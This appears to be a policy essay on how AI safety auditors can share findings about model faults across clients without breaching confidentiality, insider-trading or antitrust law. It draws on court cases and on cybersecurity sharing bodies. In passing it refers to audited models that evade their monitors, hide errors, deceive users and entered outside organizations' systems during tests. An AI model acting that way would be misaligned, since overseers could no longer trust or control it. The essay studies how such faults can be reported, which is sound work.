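Auditors also need to distinguish a client's secrets from their own skills. The EU directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work, and American courts draw a similar line. These rules developed for employees who change jobs, so a firm with several clients can rely on them only by analogy. An auditor who has learned that models explain away evidence of a real network can reasonably look for that behavior in every audit. But copying one client's unpublished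 jailbreak prompt into a test for another uses the first client's secret, even if the auditor never says where the prompt came from.

### Two auditors sued for opposite reasons

Two American cases show that an auditor with several clients can be liable both for keeping quiet and for speaking up. The first is *Fund of Funds, Ltd. v. Arthur Andersen & Co.*, described by the federal judge Stewart (1982). An offshore mutual fund bought oil, gas and mineral interests from companies run by John King, a Denver investor, who had promised prices no less favorable than he charged his other customers. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited both the fund and King's companies. The same partner and manager ran the audits of King's main company and of the fund's natural-resources account, and they used King's records for both.

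Andersen's own papers for 1968 showed that King's profit was 62.0% of the price on sales to the fund, compared with 16.8% and 37.8% on sales to two affiliated companies. Andersen did not tell the fund, and it gave the fund's accounts a clean opinion.

A second claim concerned sham sales. In late 1968, King arranged for a brokerage to buy a tenth of one of the fund's holdings, and lent the brokerage the down payment, so that the fund could mark up the other nine tenths. Andersen learned of the loan in January 1969. A year later, King arranged a similar sale to an oilman who was badly short of cash, and the fund used the price to value its Arctic interests at $119 million. Andersen also audited both buyers. It was in much the same position as Irregular, with a recurring anomaly spread across its own clients' files, but Andersen knew about part of it at the time.

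Andersen argued that it had no right to reveal King's costs. Stewart rejected the defense, noting that the firm had used King's records to audit the fund. Andersen had also promised in its engagement letter to report any irregularities it found. According to trial testimony, an auditor in this position could urge one client to disclose the information, tell the other that it held relevant information it could not share, or resign from one of the accounts. Andersen had done none of these. The jury set damages at about $48 million for the overcharges and $33 million for the revaluation, before adjustments for earlier settlements and interest. Stewart set aside some of the securities-law findings but upheld the findings of fraud and breach of contract.

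Alexander Grant, another accounting firm, took the opposite course. In January 1978 it worked out from a financial statement that its client Consolidata, which handled other companies' payrolls, was $150,000 short. Many of Consolidata's customers were also Grant's clients. Grant twice asked Consolidata to warn them, and Consolidata refused. The day after the second refusal, Grant began calling the shared clients and advising them to stop sending Consolidata money. Most canceled their contracts, and Consolidata closed ten days after the calls.

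Consolidata sued, and its founder, Joel Wagenheim, brought a related claim. A jury awarded Consolidata $350,000. On appeal, Judge Strausbaugh (1983) upheld Grant's liability to Consolidata but ordered a new trial on the amount of damages, and reversed a separate award to Wagenheim. The judge described the case as apparently the first of its kind in the country.

Grant had not given its clients any of Consolidata's figures. The court considered the warnings "equivalent to, or perhaps even worse than, a complete disclosure", because the clients could not judge the danger for themselves. Strausbaugh accepted that an overriding public interest can sometimes justify disclosure. But Grant should first have investigated whether Consolidata was committing fraud and whether the clients were about to suffer serious losses. There was also evidence that Consolidata could have recovered.

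The two rulings are compatible, but they leave an auditor few safe options. Andersen had certified one client's accounts while holding evidence against them. Grant had in effect revealed Consolidata's secret to people outside its work for Consolidata. An AI auditor that knows from one client that a shared test is broken risks repeating Andersen's mistake if it gives another client a clean report based on that test, and Grant's if it warns the second client in a way that reveals the first one's trouble. Even saying "we know something we can't tell you", the second option mentioned at Andersen's trial, may not be safe, since a vague warning was enough to make Grant liable.

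English law seems to put less pressure on auditors to speak. Chambers' *Recent ruling highlights different disclosure requirements for accountants and solicitors* reports that a judge compared accountants to estate agents, who learn secrets from many sellers and are not expected to pass them to buyers. Neither American case creates a general duty to share findings across clients. Andersen's liability depended heavily on the overlap between its audits and on its express promise to report irregularities.

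### When an anomaly could move a share price

Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are listed companies, and Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. A serious anomaly that the public doesn't know about could therefore be inside information. Under American law, it would qualify if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Most audit findings are too minor, but a fault that forced a company to withdraw its main model could easily qualify. A fault is more likely to qualify at Anthropic, whose business depends on one family of models, than at Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

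According to the law firm WilmerHale, a person can be criminally liable for trading on important non-public information taken in breach of a duty of confidentiality. This would clearly cover an auditor's employee who sold a client's shares after finding a fault. It used to be less clear whether someone who only heard about the fault through an exchange between auditors would be liable. WilmerHale describes a case in which a court dismissed securities-fraud charges against a Mr. Kim over information from a fellow member of a business leaders' organization, because a promise of secrecy between members did not create the kind of relationship the law required. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule that came too late for that case now treats an agreement to keep information confidential as sufficient, but at least one court has doubted that this is enough without a promise not to trade. Auditors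 who exchange findings should therefore promise both to keep them confidential and not to trade on them.

The promise not to trade should also cover companies that are not the auditor's clients. In 2024 a California jury found a pharmaceutical executive, Matthew Panuwat, liable for using confidential news about his own employer to trade in the securities of a similar company. An auditor could face the same accusation if it found a fault at OpenAI, which is not listed, had reason to think that Google's models shared the fault, and then sold Alphabet shares. De-identification would not remove the risk, because knowing that the fault is widespread may be enough for a trader.

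Rules on inside information don't prevent auditors from sharing findings in confidence. In the United States, a person who passes on inside information is generally liable only if they do so in breach of a duty and for personal benefit. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter. For the securities it covers, it forbids disclosing inside information except in the normal course of a person's job or duties. An auditor is in a better position if its contract makes sharing findings part of its job.

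### An engagement clause that permits sharing

The companies in the White House accord are about to hire external auditors, so this is a good time to settle the confidentiality terms. Developers can evidently agree in advance to pool some information, as four did for METR's joint risk report.

The clause should first allow the auditor to compare the client's results with those of its other clients inside the firm. It should then set different conditions for each kind of information that the auditor might pass on. Some of it would go only to a custodian, a trusted third party that holds the raw reports and releases nothing that identifies a client. A workable set of conditions might look like this:

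| What the auditor shares | Who may receive it | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| A test method | Anyone | Object only if it contains the client's own secrets |
| An anomaly type | All auditors in the exchange | Receive a copy |
| A de-identified finding | All auditors in the exchange | Review the draft and correct errors |
| A named finding, with the model version and run | The custodian only | Correct errors, and decide whether the name goes further |
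| A raw transcript | The custodian or a named investigator | Give or refuse consent each time |

Before sharing a transcript, the auditor may also need permission from any outside organization whose data appears in it. For transcripts of Irregular's tests, that might include the organizations whose systems the models entered.

With so few developers, removing names is not enough to de-identify a report. The clause could require that a well-informed reader at another developer be unable to identify the client by combining the report with public information. It should also require that the report remain accurate after the changes. If the auditor can't meet both conditions, it should send the finding to the custodian and give the other auditors only the anomaly type.

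The client should have a fixed period, perhaps five working days, to point out factual errors, identifying details and trade secrets in a draft. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct mistakes in audit reports in general, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. The auditor would make the final decision and could go ahead if the client did not reply in time. A neutral person could quickly settle disputes over whether a passage identifies the client or reveals a trade secret.

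Letting clients veto reports would damage the pool because they would have most reason to block the most serious findings. Even if they blocked half of all reports at random, six auditors' chance of finding the rare fault in the earlier example would fall by about two thirds.

The permission to share should outlast the engagement, since an auditor may notice a pattern only after moving on to other clients. All clients should also sign the same terms, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could choose the auditor with the weakest clause.

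Five working days is too long in an emergency. In July, auditors would have had only about a day to warn each other in time to prevent anything. The clause therefore needs an exception for credible evidence of serious harm that is under way or imminent. Under it, the auditor would notify the client and could warn others within 24 hours, or at once if waiting would make the harm worse.

Auditors should not count on a general public-interest defense in place of such a clause. Osborne Clarke's *Dispute resolution* describes an English case in which a bank hired private investigators under strict confidentiality terms. The investigators passed documents to outsiders, including regulators in Cyprus and the United States, and argued unsuccessfully that the bank's alleged crimes were serious enough to justify the disclosures.

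An auditor who uses the urgent exception should first check the evidence as far as time allows, which Grant had not done. The warning should state what the model did, in what kind of test, how certain the auditor is, and what recipients should look for in their own logs, so that they can judge the danger themselves.

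## When does sharing break competition law?

Auditors can share a good deal about faults without breaking competition law, provided they don't discuss prices or release plans, or make joint business decisions. A client's consent doesn't by itself make the sharing lawful, because it waives only the client's own right to secrecy, and competition law also protects customers and rivals.

### How an exchange could harm competition

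Information sharing between auditors could affect two markets. Auditors compete for clients on price, speed and method, while developers compete on the price and quality of their models and how soon they release them.

Auditors would harm competition in their own market if they compared fees or bids, and they could also harm it by agreeing on terms meant to improve safety. Suppose several auditors decide that the usual 48 to 72 hours is too short for a safety test, and agree that none of them will accept less than two weeks. They may be right about safety, but they have agreed to stop competing on speed. Any one of them could insist on two weeks independently, and a regulator could set the same minimum for everyone.

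In the developers' market, the main danger is that a fault report also reveals a rival's plans. If an auditor reports that a named company's unreleased model hides its errors and needs two months of retraining, the other developers learn that they won't face that model for two months, so they could delay a price cut. A report that describes the fault but omits the company and the timetable gives them much less to act on.

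Developers could also coordinate through a shared auditor, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In 2015, a US federal appeals court found that Apple had been the hub for five publishers who wanted to raise e-book prices. Each publisher's dealings with Apple were a spoke, but the conspiracy also needed a rim, an agreement among the publishers themselves. When Irregular told OpenAI that other developers had related incidents, that was at most a spoke. It would look much more like a conspiracy if Irregular had told each client that the others would postpone their next models provided that client did the same, and all four had gone along.

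A boycott is the other main risk. Auditors might agree not to work for any developer that hides its faults or refuses to let them share findings. The US Supreme Court considered something similar in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association ran a testing laboratory, and gas companies refused to supply gas for burners that lacked its seal of approval. A manufacturer that had failed the tests twice said they were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Court allowed its lawsuit to proceed. Since 1985, the Court has mostly reserved automatic condemnation for boycotters that have market power or control something their target needs to compete. Auditors could be in that position if developers can't release a model, or keep a public promise, without them.

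This complicates the idea of a standard contract clause that permits sharing. If auditors jointly impose the clause, they are jointly refusing to work with any developer that rejects it. To avoid this, each auditor can propose the clause separately, or developers could include it in their own commitments to the government.

### How American courts treat exchanged information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their effects, which is known as the per se rule. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a competitive benefit, and the plaintiff can reply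 that the defendants could have achieved that benefit with less harm.

An exchange of information can be evidence of a secret price-fixing agreement, or it can itself be an unlawful agreement, as in *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Makers of cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States told one another, on request, the prices they had most recently charged or quoted particular customers. Although they had not agreed to keep to those prices, the Supreme Court found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were interchangeable, and buyers chose on price.

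The Court took a more favorable view of information exchange in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), which concerned plasterboard manufacturers who phoned rivals to check their prices. It held that exchanging such information is not always harmful and can make a market more competitive. Courts therefore have to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows how courts assess whether sharing information breaks competition law. An employee accused fourteen oil and petrochemical companies of holding down salaries by exchanging detailed pay data. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead. It considered how recent and specific the data was, whether the public could see it, and whether the companies met to discuss it. Using a consultant to process the data did not protect the companies.

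Under these tests, the small number of developers making the most capable models counts against an AI exchange, but the type of information shared counts in its favor. A description of how a model evades its monitor is technical, contains no pricing information, and helps recipients improve their products. Felstead thinks that incident sharing between developers is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge under the rule of reason. Sharing between auditors should pose no greater risk to competition between developers, but the analysis must also cover competition between auditors.

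Removing names helps only if readers can't work out whose data they are seeing. Chicken buyers have sued processors that subscribed to Agri Stats, a company that collects figures from meat producers and sends them comparative reports. The buyers alleged that processors could identify each other's figures even though the reports left out names. The Justice Department also sued Agri Stats in September 2023. A fault exchange among six developers would face the same objection if it circulated anything commercially useful.

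### Why safety alone is a weak defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work on buildings and bridges. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true, holding that the rule of reason does not allow "a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, and only Congress could make an exception for engineers.

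The auditors who agreed never to accept a two-week job with a two-day deadline would have much the same problem. So would developers who agreed to release models more slowly because racing is dangerous.

A safety argument can still help a defendant who shows that cooperation makes competition work better. For instance, an exchange that helps every developer find a hidden fault may give customers more reliable models while leaving developers free to compete on everything else. A court can weigh better quality as a competitive benefit, so participants would do well to describe the exchange in those terms from the start.

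Auditors who exchange reports should also be careful with their secrecy rules. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had jointly refused to give insurers their patients' X-rays, arguing that insurers might misread them and deny necessary care. The Supreme Court rejected this defense. An exchange can reasonably require its members to keep one another's reports confidential, but a rule that no member may show its own findings to customers, insurers or regulators would be much harder to defend.

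### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies and looser coordination, which it calls "concerted practices". The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines treat some information exchanges as restrictions "by object", which means the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. Examples include exchanges about future prices, capacity and commercial strategy, and about future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A detailed report on an unreleased model could fall into that last group.

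A single disclosure can be enough to break competition law. The Commission also presumes that a company that receives a rival's sensitive information will use it, unless the company publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it to the authorities. A developer that accidentally receives another developer's launch date should therefore take one of these steps rather than just keep the information.

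For other exchanges, the Commission examines the likely effects, considering how concentrated the market is and how old, detailed and public the information is. It sets no fixed age at which data becomes harmless. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how much concentration matters. In 1998 the court upheld a decision against tractor manufacturers that had pooled detailed British sales data, although they had not exchanged prices. A few manufacturers dominated the market, and the data let them follow one another's sales closely. In 2006 the court held that a Spanish register of borrowers who had failed to repay loans did not, in principle, restrict competition if the market was not highly concentrated, lenders could not identify one another, and all lenders had access on equal terms.

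A fault database is more like the loan register than the tractor data, because it records problems rather than sales. But the market for frontier models is highly concentrated, so the database would fail the first of those conditions, which makes the other two more important.

An auditor can be liable even though it sells no models. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organized meetings and handled data for a cartel of chemical producers. It did not operate in the chemicals market, but in 2015 the court upheld its fines. The guidelines also cover information exchanged indirectly through a common supplier or other third party.

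The treaty exempts agreements that bring economic or technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restriction is indispensable to that benefit and does not eliminate competition. This probably gives participants somewhat more room than American law does to justify sharing on safety grounds, but they must still show that each item they share is necessary.

The Commission's 2021 decision on car emissions is the most useful guide to technical cooperation. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an arrangement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by revealing it. The three had developed systems for cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. Each learned from this that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other work, including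 a common filler neck for the tanks and quality standards for the fluid. Auditors could similarly agree on a format for reporting faults, but developers could not use the exchange to agree on how far to fix them.

### The safety zone that disappeared

American companies used to have a numerical rule for exchanging sensitive data. It came from statements on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in the 1990s, but lawyers in many industries relied on it. The agencies said that, absent extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

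- A third party, such as a trade association, consultant or university, managed the survey.
- The data that participants supplied was more than three months old.
- At least five participants contributed to each published statistic.
- No participant accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- The results were aggregated enough that readers could not work out any participant's figures.

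The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make data valuable to competitors even when it is more than three months old.

The conditions would have suited an annual summary of AI faults better than an urgent warning. On 27 July 2026, when Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents, the three-month rule would have excluded everything after 27 April, including Google's cases in May and Meta's in July. The other conditions are easier to meet. Only four developers are known to have had the Irregular fault, one fewer than required, but all six companies in the White House accord could contribute to a statistic if those with no cases also reported. The custodian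 would have to weight the contributions carefully. If Anthropic supplied its 141,006 runs and the other five supplied 20,000 each, Anthropic would account for about 59% of the total. If the custodian instead averaged the six developers' rates, each would count for about 17%.

Companies could break these conditions without breaking the law. The agencies wrote them for prices and wages, which are more sensitive than most faults. An exchange could still follow them for its published statistics to show that it took care, but doing so no longer guarantees protection from a legal challenge.

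In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their broader 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines had their own safety zones, one for collaborators with no more than 20% of the market and one for research collaborations with at least three other independent efforts that could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped the leading AI developers. The bigger loss was the explanation of how the agencies would analyze a collaboration outside the zones. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, was one of two commissioners who opposed the withdrawal.

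Neither document seems to have a general replacement, though the agencies issued guidelines in January 2025 on business practices that affect workers. Under those guidelines, employers who exchange pay data may break the law, even if they do so through a third party. This is relevant to auditors who compete for the same few safety researchers, but the guidelines don't cover exchanges of technical information.

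### What the cybersecurity statement still offers

When the agencies made those withdrawals, they left in place a more relevant joint statement from April 2014, in which they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and limited in scope, unlike prices or business plans, and that sharing it makes networks more secure. A competitor that receives a virus signature, for example, learns almost nothing about what the company sharing it will charge.

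Much of this applies to an anomaly type or a test method, but it applies less well to a finding about an unreleased model, which can reveal the model's capabilities and when it might be ready. The statement concerns cybersecurity, so an exchange about models that deceive their users could rely on it only by analogy. Congress later gave companies a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat information, but it doesn't cover AI faults in general.

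An exchange that wants a more specific answer can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department replies that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. In 2000 it had no objection to an electricity research institute's program for sharing cybersecurity information, and in 2014 it took the same view of TruSTAR, a platform where companies could report cyber incidents anonymously.

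A favorable letter states only the department's present intention and doesn't bind later officials, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Felstead found no sign in 2025 that AI developers had asked for one, and suggests they feared a non-committal answer that would invite an investigation. Auditors have less to fear if they apply with a narrow plan and written rules. They would need to exclude fees, customers and release dates, and explain who sees the raw reports. The process is too slow for an emergency, so they should apply before they need a letter.

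### The argument over a waiver in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Congress had taken up the question. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill.

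The dispute became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would eventually seek a global arrangement. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support.

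The essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption to start work.

Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes their own subscriptions to the companies' chatbots less valuable. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide and want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no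 internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they may not need to. They will need to prove an agreement, and public praise for a rival's proposal is weaker evidence of one than a commitment to delay a particular model. Their use of Amodei's request for a waiver is more worrying for anyone planning an exchange. They present the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as proof of intent. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to ask for a waiver, although the plaintiffs say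 they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The government has been skeptical. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position against newcomers. That article describes the request as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, so the two sides may have been arguing about different proposals.

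Critics outside the government have made similar accusations. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller objects more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Two suggested business review letters. One of them asked for prompt replies and warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another contributor cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not trade competition for safety, and preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal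 a law. At least one contributor would have accepted an exemption.

The Chamber had asked them about competitors who slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. That is a much harder case than sharing fault reports, so experts who think existing law can handle it should be even more confident that the law can handle fault reports. The companies' concern about cost is still reasonable, because defending a case for years is expensive even if the defendant wins, and guidance from the agencies would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

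### Sharing a warning without agreeing to slow down

A fault report gives developers a reason to change their plans, but each still decides how. One may delay its model, another may add a safeguard, and a third may conclude that its model doesn't have the fault. If all three delay, the similar timing alone does not prove an agreement. An agreement to slow down removes each company's freedom to decide for itself and the pressure to find a faster or better fix.

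Felstead examines a scheme that falls between the two, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would hire the same auditor and promise to pause certain work whenever the auditor reported that any of them had failed a test for dangerous capabilities. One company's failure would restrict its rivals' output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the promise could still count as a coordinated restriction.

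The table applies these distinctions to an exchange. The assessments are rough, because no court has ruled on one.

| What happens | Probable position under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Auditors share a test method or an anomaly type | Rule of reason, with low risk |
| An auditor tells rivals about a named, unreleased model and its launch date | Rule of reason, with substantial risk |
| Each developer reads a warning and decides alone whether to delay | No agreement, so no violation |
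| Developers promise to pause if any of them fails a test | Possible output restriction, with high risk |
| Auditors agree on minimum fees | Illegal per se |
| A law requires developers to pause | No violation by complying |

The last row helps explain why legislation could be a better route to a slowdown than a waiver. Felstead notes that developers who pause because the law requires it would not violate antitrust law. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such legislation.

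An exchange of fault reports can start without it. Its warnings should describe the fault, the evidence and the tests that would reveal it, and leave out any recommendation about when to release a model. If a fault is so serious that every developer ought to stop, the auditors should take the evidence to a government body that can order a halt. They can still tell each developer how dangerous they think the fault is, but they should not collect developers' promises about what they will do next or tell one developer what another has decided.

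## How well do cybersecurity's sharing bodies work?

Cybersecurity companies and their customers have pooled sensitive reports for years, even with competitors. It is harder to tell how many attacks this has prevented, because the sharing bodies mostly count the reports their members send. The evidence shows that a large volume of reports is of little use if nobody checks them or if most members only receive reports and send none. AI developers and governments have begun to copy these bodies, but have so far given auditors little role.

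### One report's path through an ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership organization that collects reports of attacks from companies in one industry, checks them and sends out warnings. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* describe how this works in finance.

Suppose a bank finds that intruders got into its network through a malicious web address. The bank enters the details on the center's online platform or emails them to its analysts. Software confirms that the report comes from a member and extracts the technical traces of the attack, such as the web address. It compares these traces with earlier reports and outside databases, and an analyst assesses the report. The center then sends an alert to selected groups of members, leaving out the bank's name unless the bank has explicitly agreed to be named. Members give feedback less formally, by discussing threats on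 a chat platform and in regional calls twice a month.

The center therefore knows who sent each report, although its readers don't. A custodian of AI audit findings would work in the same way.

However, hiding the source can discourage others from sharing. Denise Anderson, who now runs the ISAC for health care, recalled that this happened in FS-ISAC's early days, when banks were reluctant to put their names to reports. The center made sharing easier, and "when they actually saw who was sharing, they shared more", Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports. Auditors could get some of this benefit by contributing under their own names while withholding their clients' names, provided that an auditor's name doesn't reveal its client.

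Every FS-ISAC report also carries a Traffic Light Protocol label, which sets how widely recipients may share the report. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes the current standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The last column of the table shows how AI auditors might use each label.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use by AI auditors |
|---|---|---|
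| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people in a meeting | A transcript for a named investigator |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organization and among its clients | A warning that auditors may pass to their own clients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organization only | A de-identified finding that auditors use to search their own records |
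| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | An anomaly type |
| CLEAR | Anyone | A test method |

FIRST's definition of AMBER could cause problems for auditors because it lets recipients pass information to clients so that the clients can protect themselves. That makes sense when a security firm hears about a new virus, but an AI auditor's clients may compete directly with the developer that the report concerns. FS-ISAC defines AMBER more narrowly, as covering only a member's own staff and service providers bound to secrecy, and applies that label to anything unmarked. Auditors would have to choose one definition. They would also have to define their "community", because FIRST otherwise assumes that GREEN information may go to the whole cybersecurity and defense community.

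FS-ISAC makes the labels binding through its membership rules, since the labels themselves are not contracts. Former members must still obey them. FS-ISAC shares members' information with its government partners only with the originator's explicit permission. Its rules keep financial regulators out of its channels, except for authorized staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. A court can still order a member to hand over what it received.

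### Rival security firms with a minimum contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer precedent than FS-ISAC, because AI auditors would report what they saw at clients, whereas a bank reports attacks on itself. The Alliance is a nonprofit through which security companies exchange information about attacks and use it to protect their customers. Its founding members include Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Cisco, which compete with one another.

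The alliance's first president, Michael Daniel, told Computerworld that members upload malicious software, web addresses and other traces of attacks to its platform, along with context such as which group is probably responsible. They also describe the likely target, "at least at a broad industry level". This protects clients fairly well, because a security firm can usually describe an attacker's tools without naming the customer where it found them.

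Members must contribute information as well as receive it. In the early version that Daniel described, each had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. A trace that the platform had not seen before earned five points, and each piece of context earned ten. A firm that sent only bare traces would need 2,000 new ones a day, but with three pieces of context for each it would need only 286. The alliance still has a minimum sharing requirement, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, although the scoring may have changed.

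The Cyber Threat Alliance (2025) advertises that its members often see one another's research 24 to 72 hours before the public does. Even one day's notice could be valuable to auditors, as it would have been in July 2026.

The alliance has lasted at least nine years, which suggests that its members think it is worth the effort. Early on, they exchanged tens of thousands of samples and other items a week, according to Palo Alto Networks, but that figure doesn't show how many customers escaped an attack as a result.

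AI auditors could not copy the daily quota, because an honest auditor may go months without finding anything serious, and a quota would tempt it to report trivia. A better minimum would be a short report on every engagement, stating which tests the auditor ran, how many runs it made and how many anomalies it found, even if it found none. Every auditor that received warnings would then also have to contribute, and the pooled reports would include the run counts needed to estimate how common a fault is. Clients would have to agree to this in their contracts.

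### Rival investigators and a common format

Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* looks for patterns in a year's worth of cases rather than warning of attacks in progress. Almost a hundred organizations contribute, including large incident-response companies, small forensics firms, police forces and insurers, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon also sells investigations, so some contributors are handing their cases to a competitor.

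They can compare those cases because Verizon puts them all into one format, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). A VERIS record lists who was behind an incident and classifies what they did under seven broad kinds of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Each kind has narrower varieties, such as phishing under social.

According to the appendix to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), contributors either use VERIS themselves or let Verizon convert their records, and Verizon tells all of them to leave out anything that might identify the people or organizations involved. Software checks the records every night for about two months, while Verizon's analysts ask contributors about problems. Most incidents must include at least seven details across 34 fields, though Verizon makes exceptions for confirmed data breaches and for attacks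 that flood a system with traffic. Verizon treats anything a contributor doesn't know as unmeasured rather than as a "no".

The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries. Third parties, such as suppliers of software or services, played a part in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous year. A single forensics firm might notice such a rise among its own clients, but could not easily tell whether it was a general trend or just reflected which clients had hired it.

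Verizon's figures are also biased, because they include only successful attacks that somebody noticed and that reached a contributor. Verizon calls the collection a sample of convenience. The 48% is therefore a share of known breaches, not any company's risk of having one. Pooled audit findings would have a similar bias if auditors reported only anomalies, which is another reason to collect the number of runs.

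The small number of AI developers is a bigger obstacle to copying Verizon. Verizon won't analyze samples smaller than five, and it gives no counts or percentages for samples under 30. The Irregular fault affected four developers, so a breakdown by developer would fall below even the lower limit. A few duplicates also matter little among Verizon's 22,000 breaches, but they would distort a pool that covers six developers. AI auditors could borrow Verizon's format and its checks, but a custodian who knows the clients' identities would have to remove the duplicates.

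The report also comes out too late to serve as a warning. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so its oldest cases were more than a year old when it came out.

Even a prompt warning doesn't guarantee a repair. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. Organizations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organization had 50% more of these flaws to fix, so the problem may have been the workload rather than a lack of information.

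### When volume depends on one contributor

The US government has tried sharing on a much larger scale. In 2016 CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes machine-readable traces of attacks, called indicators, between federal agencies, companies and other participants. Participants don't have to contribute. The figures in the table come from the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which reviews the service every two years. The totals also include defensive measures, a smaller category.

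| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

In 2024 the inspector general reported that sharing had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* adds that CISA paused its promotion of the service in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organization did not know the service existed.

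The number of indicators shared had little to do with the number of participants. Half of the participants left in 2021, but the number of indicators fell by only 18%. In 2022 just 15 more left, and the number of indicators fell by 92%.

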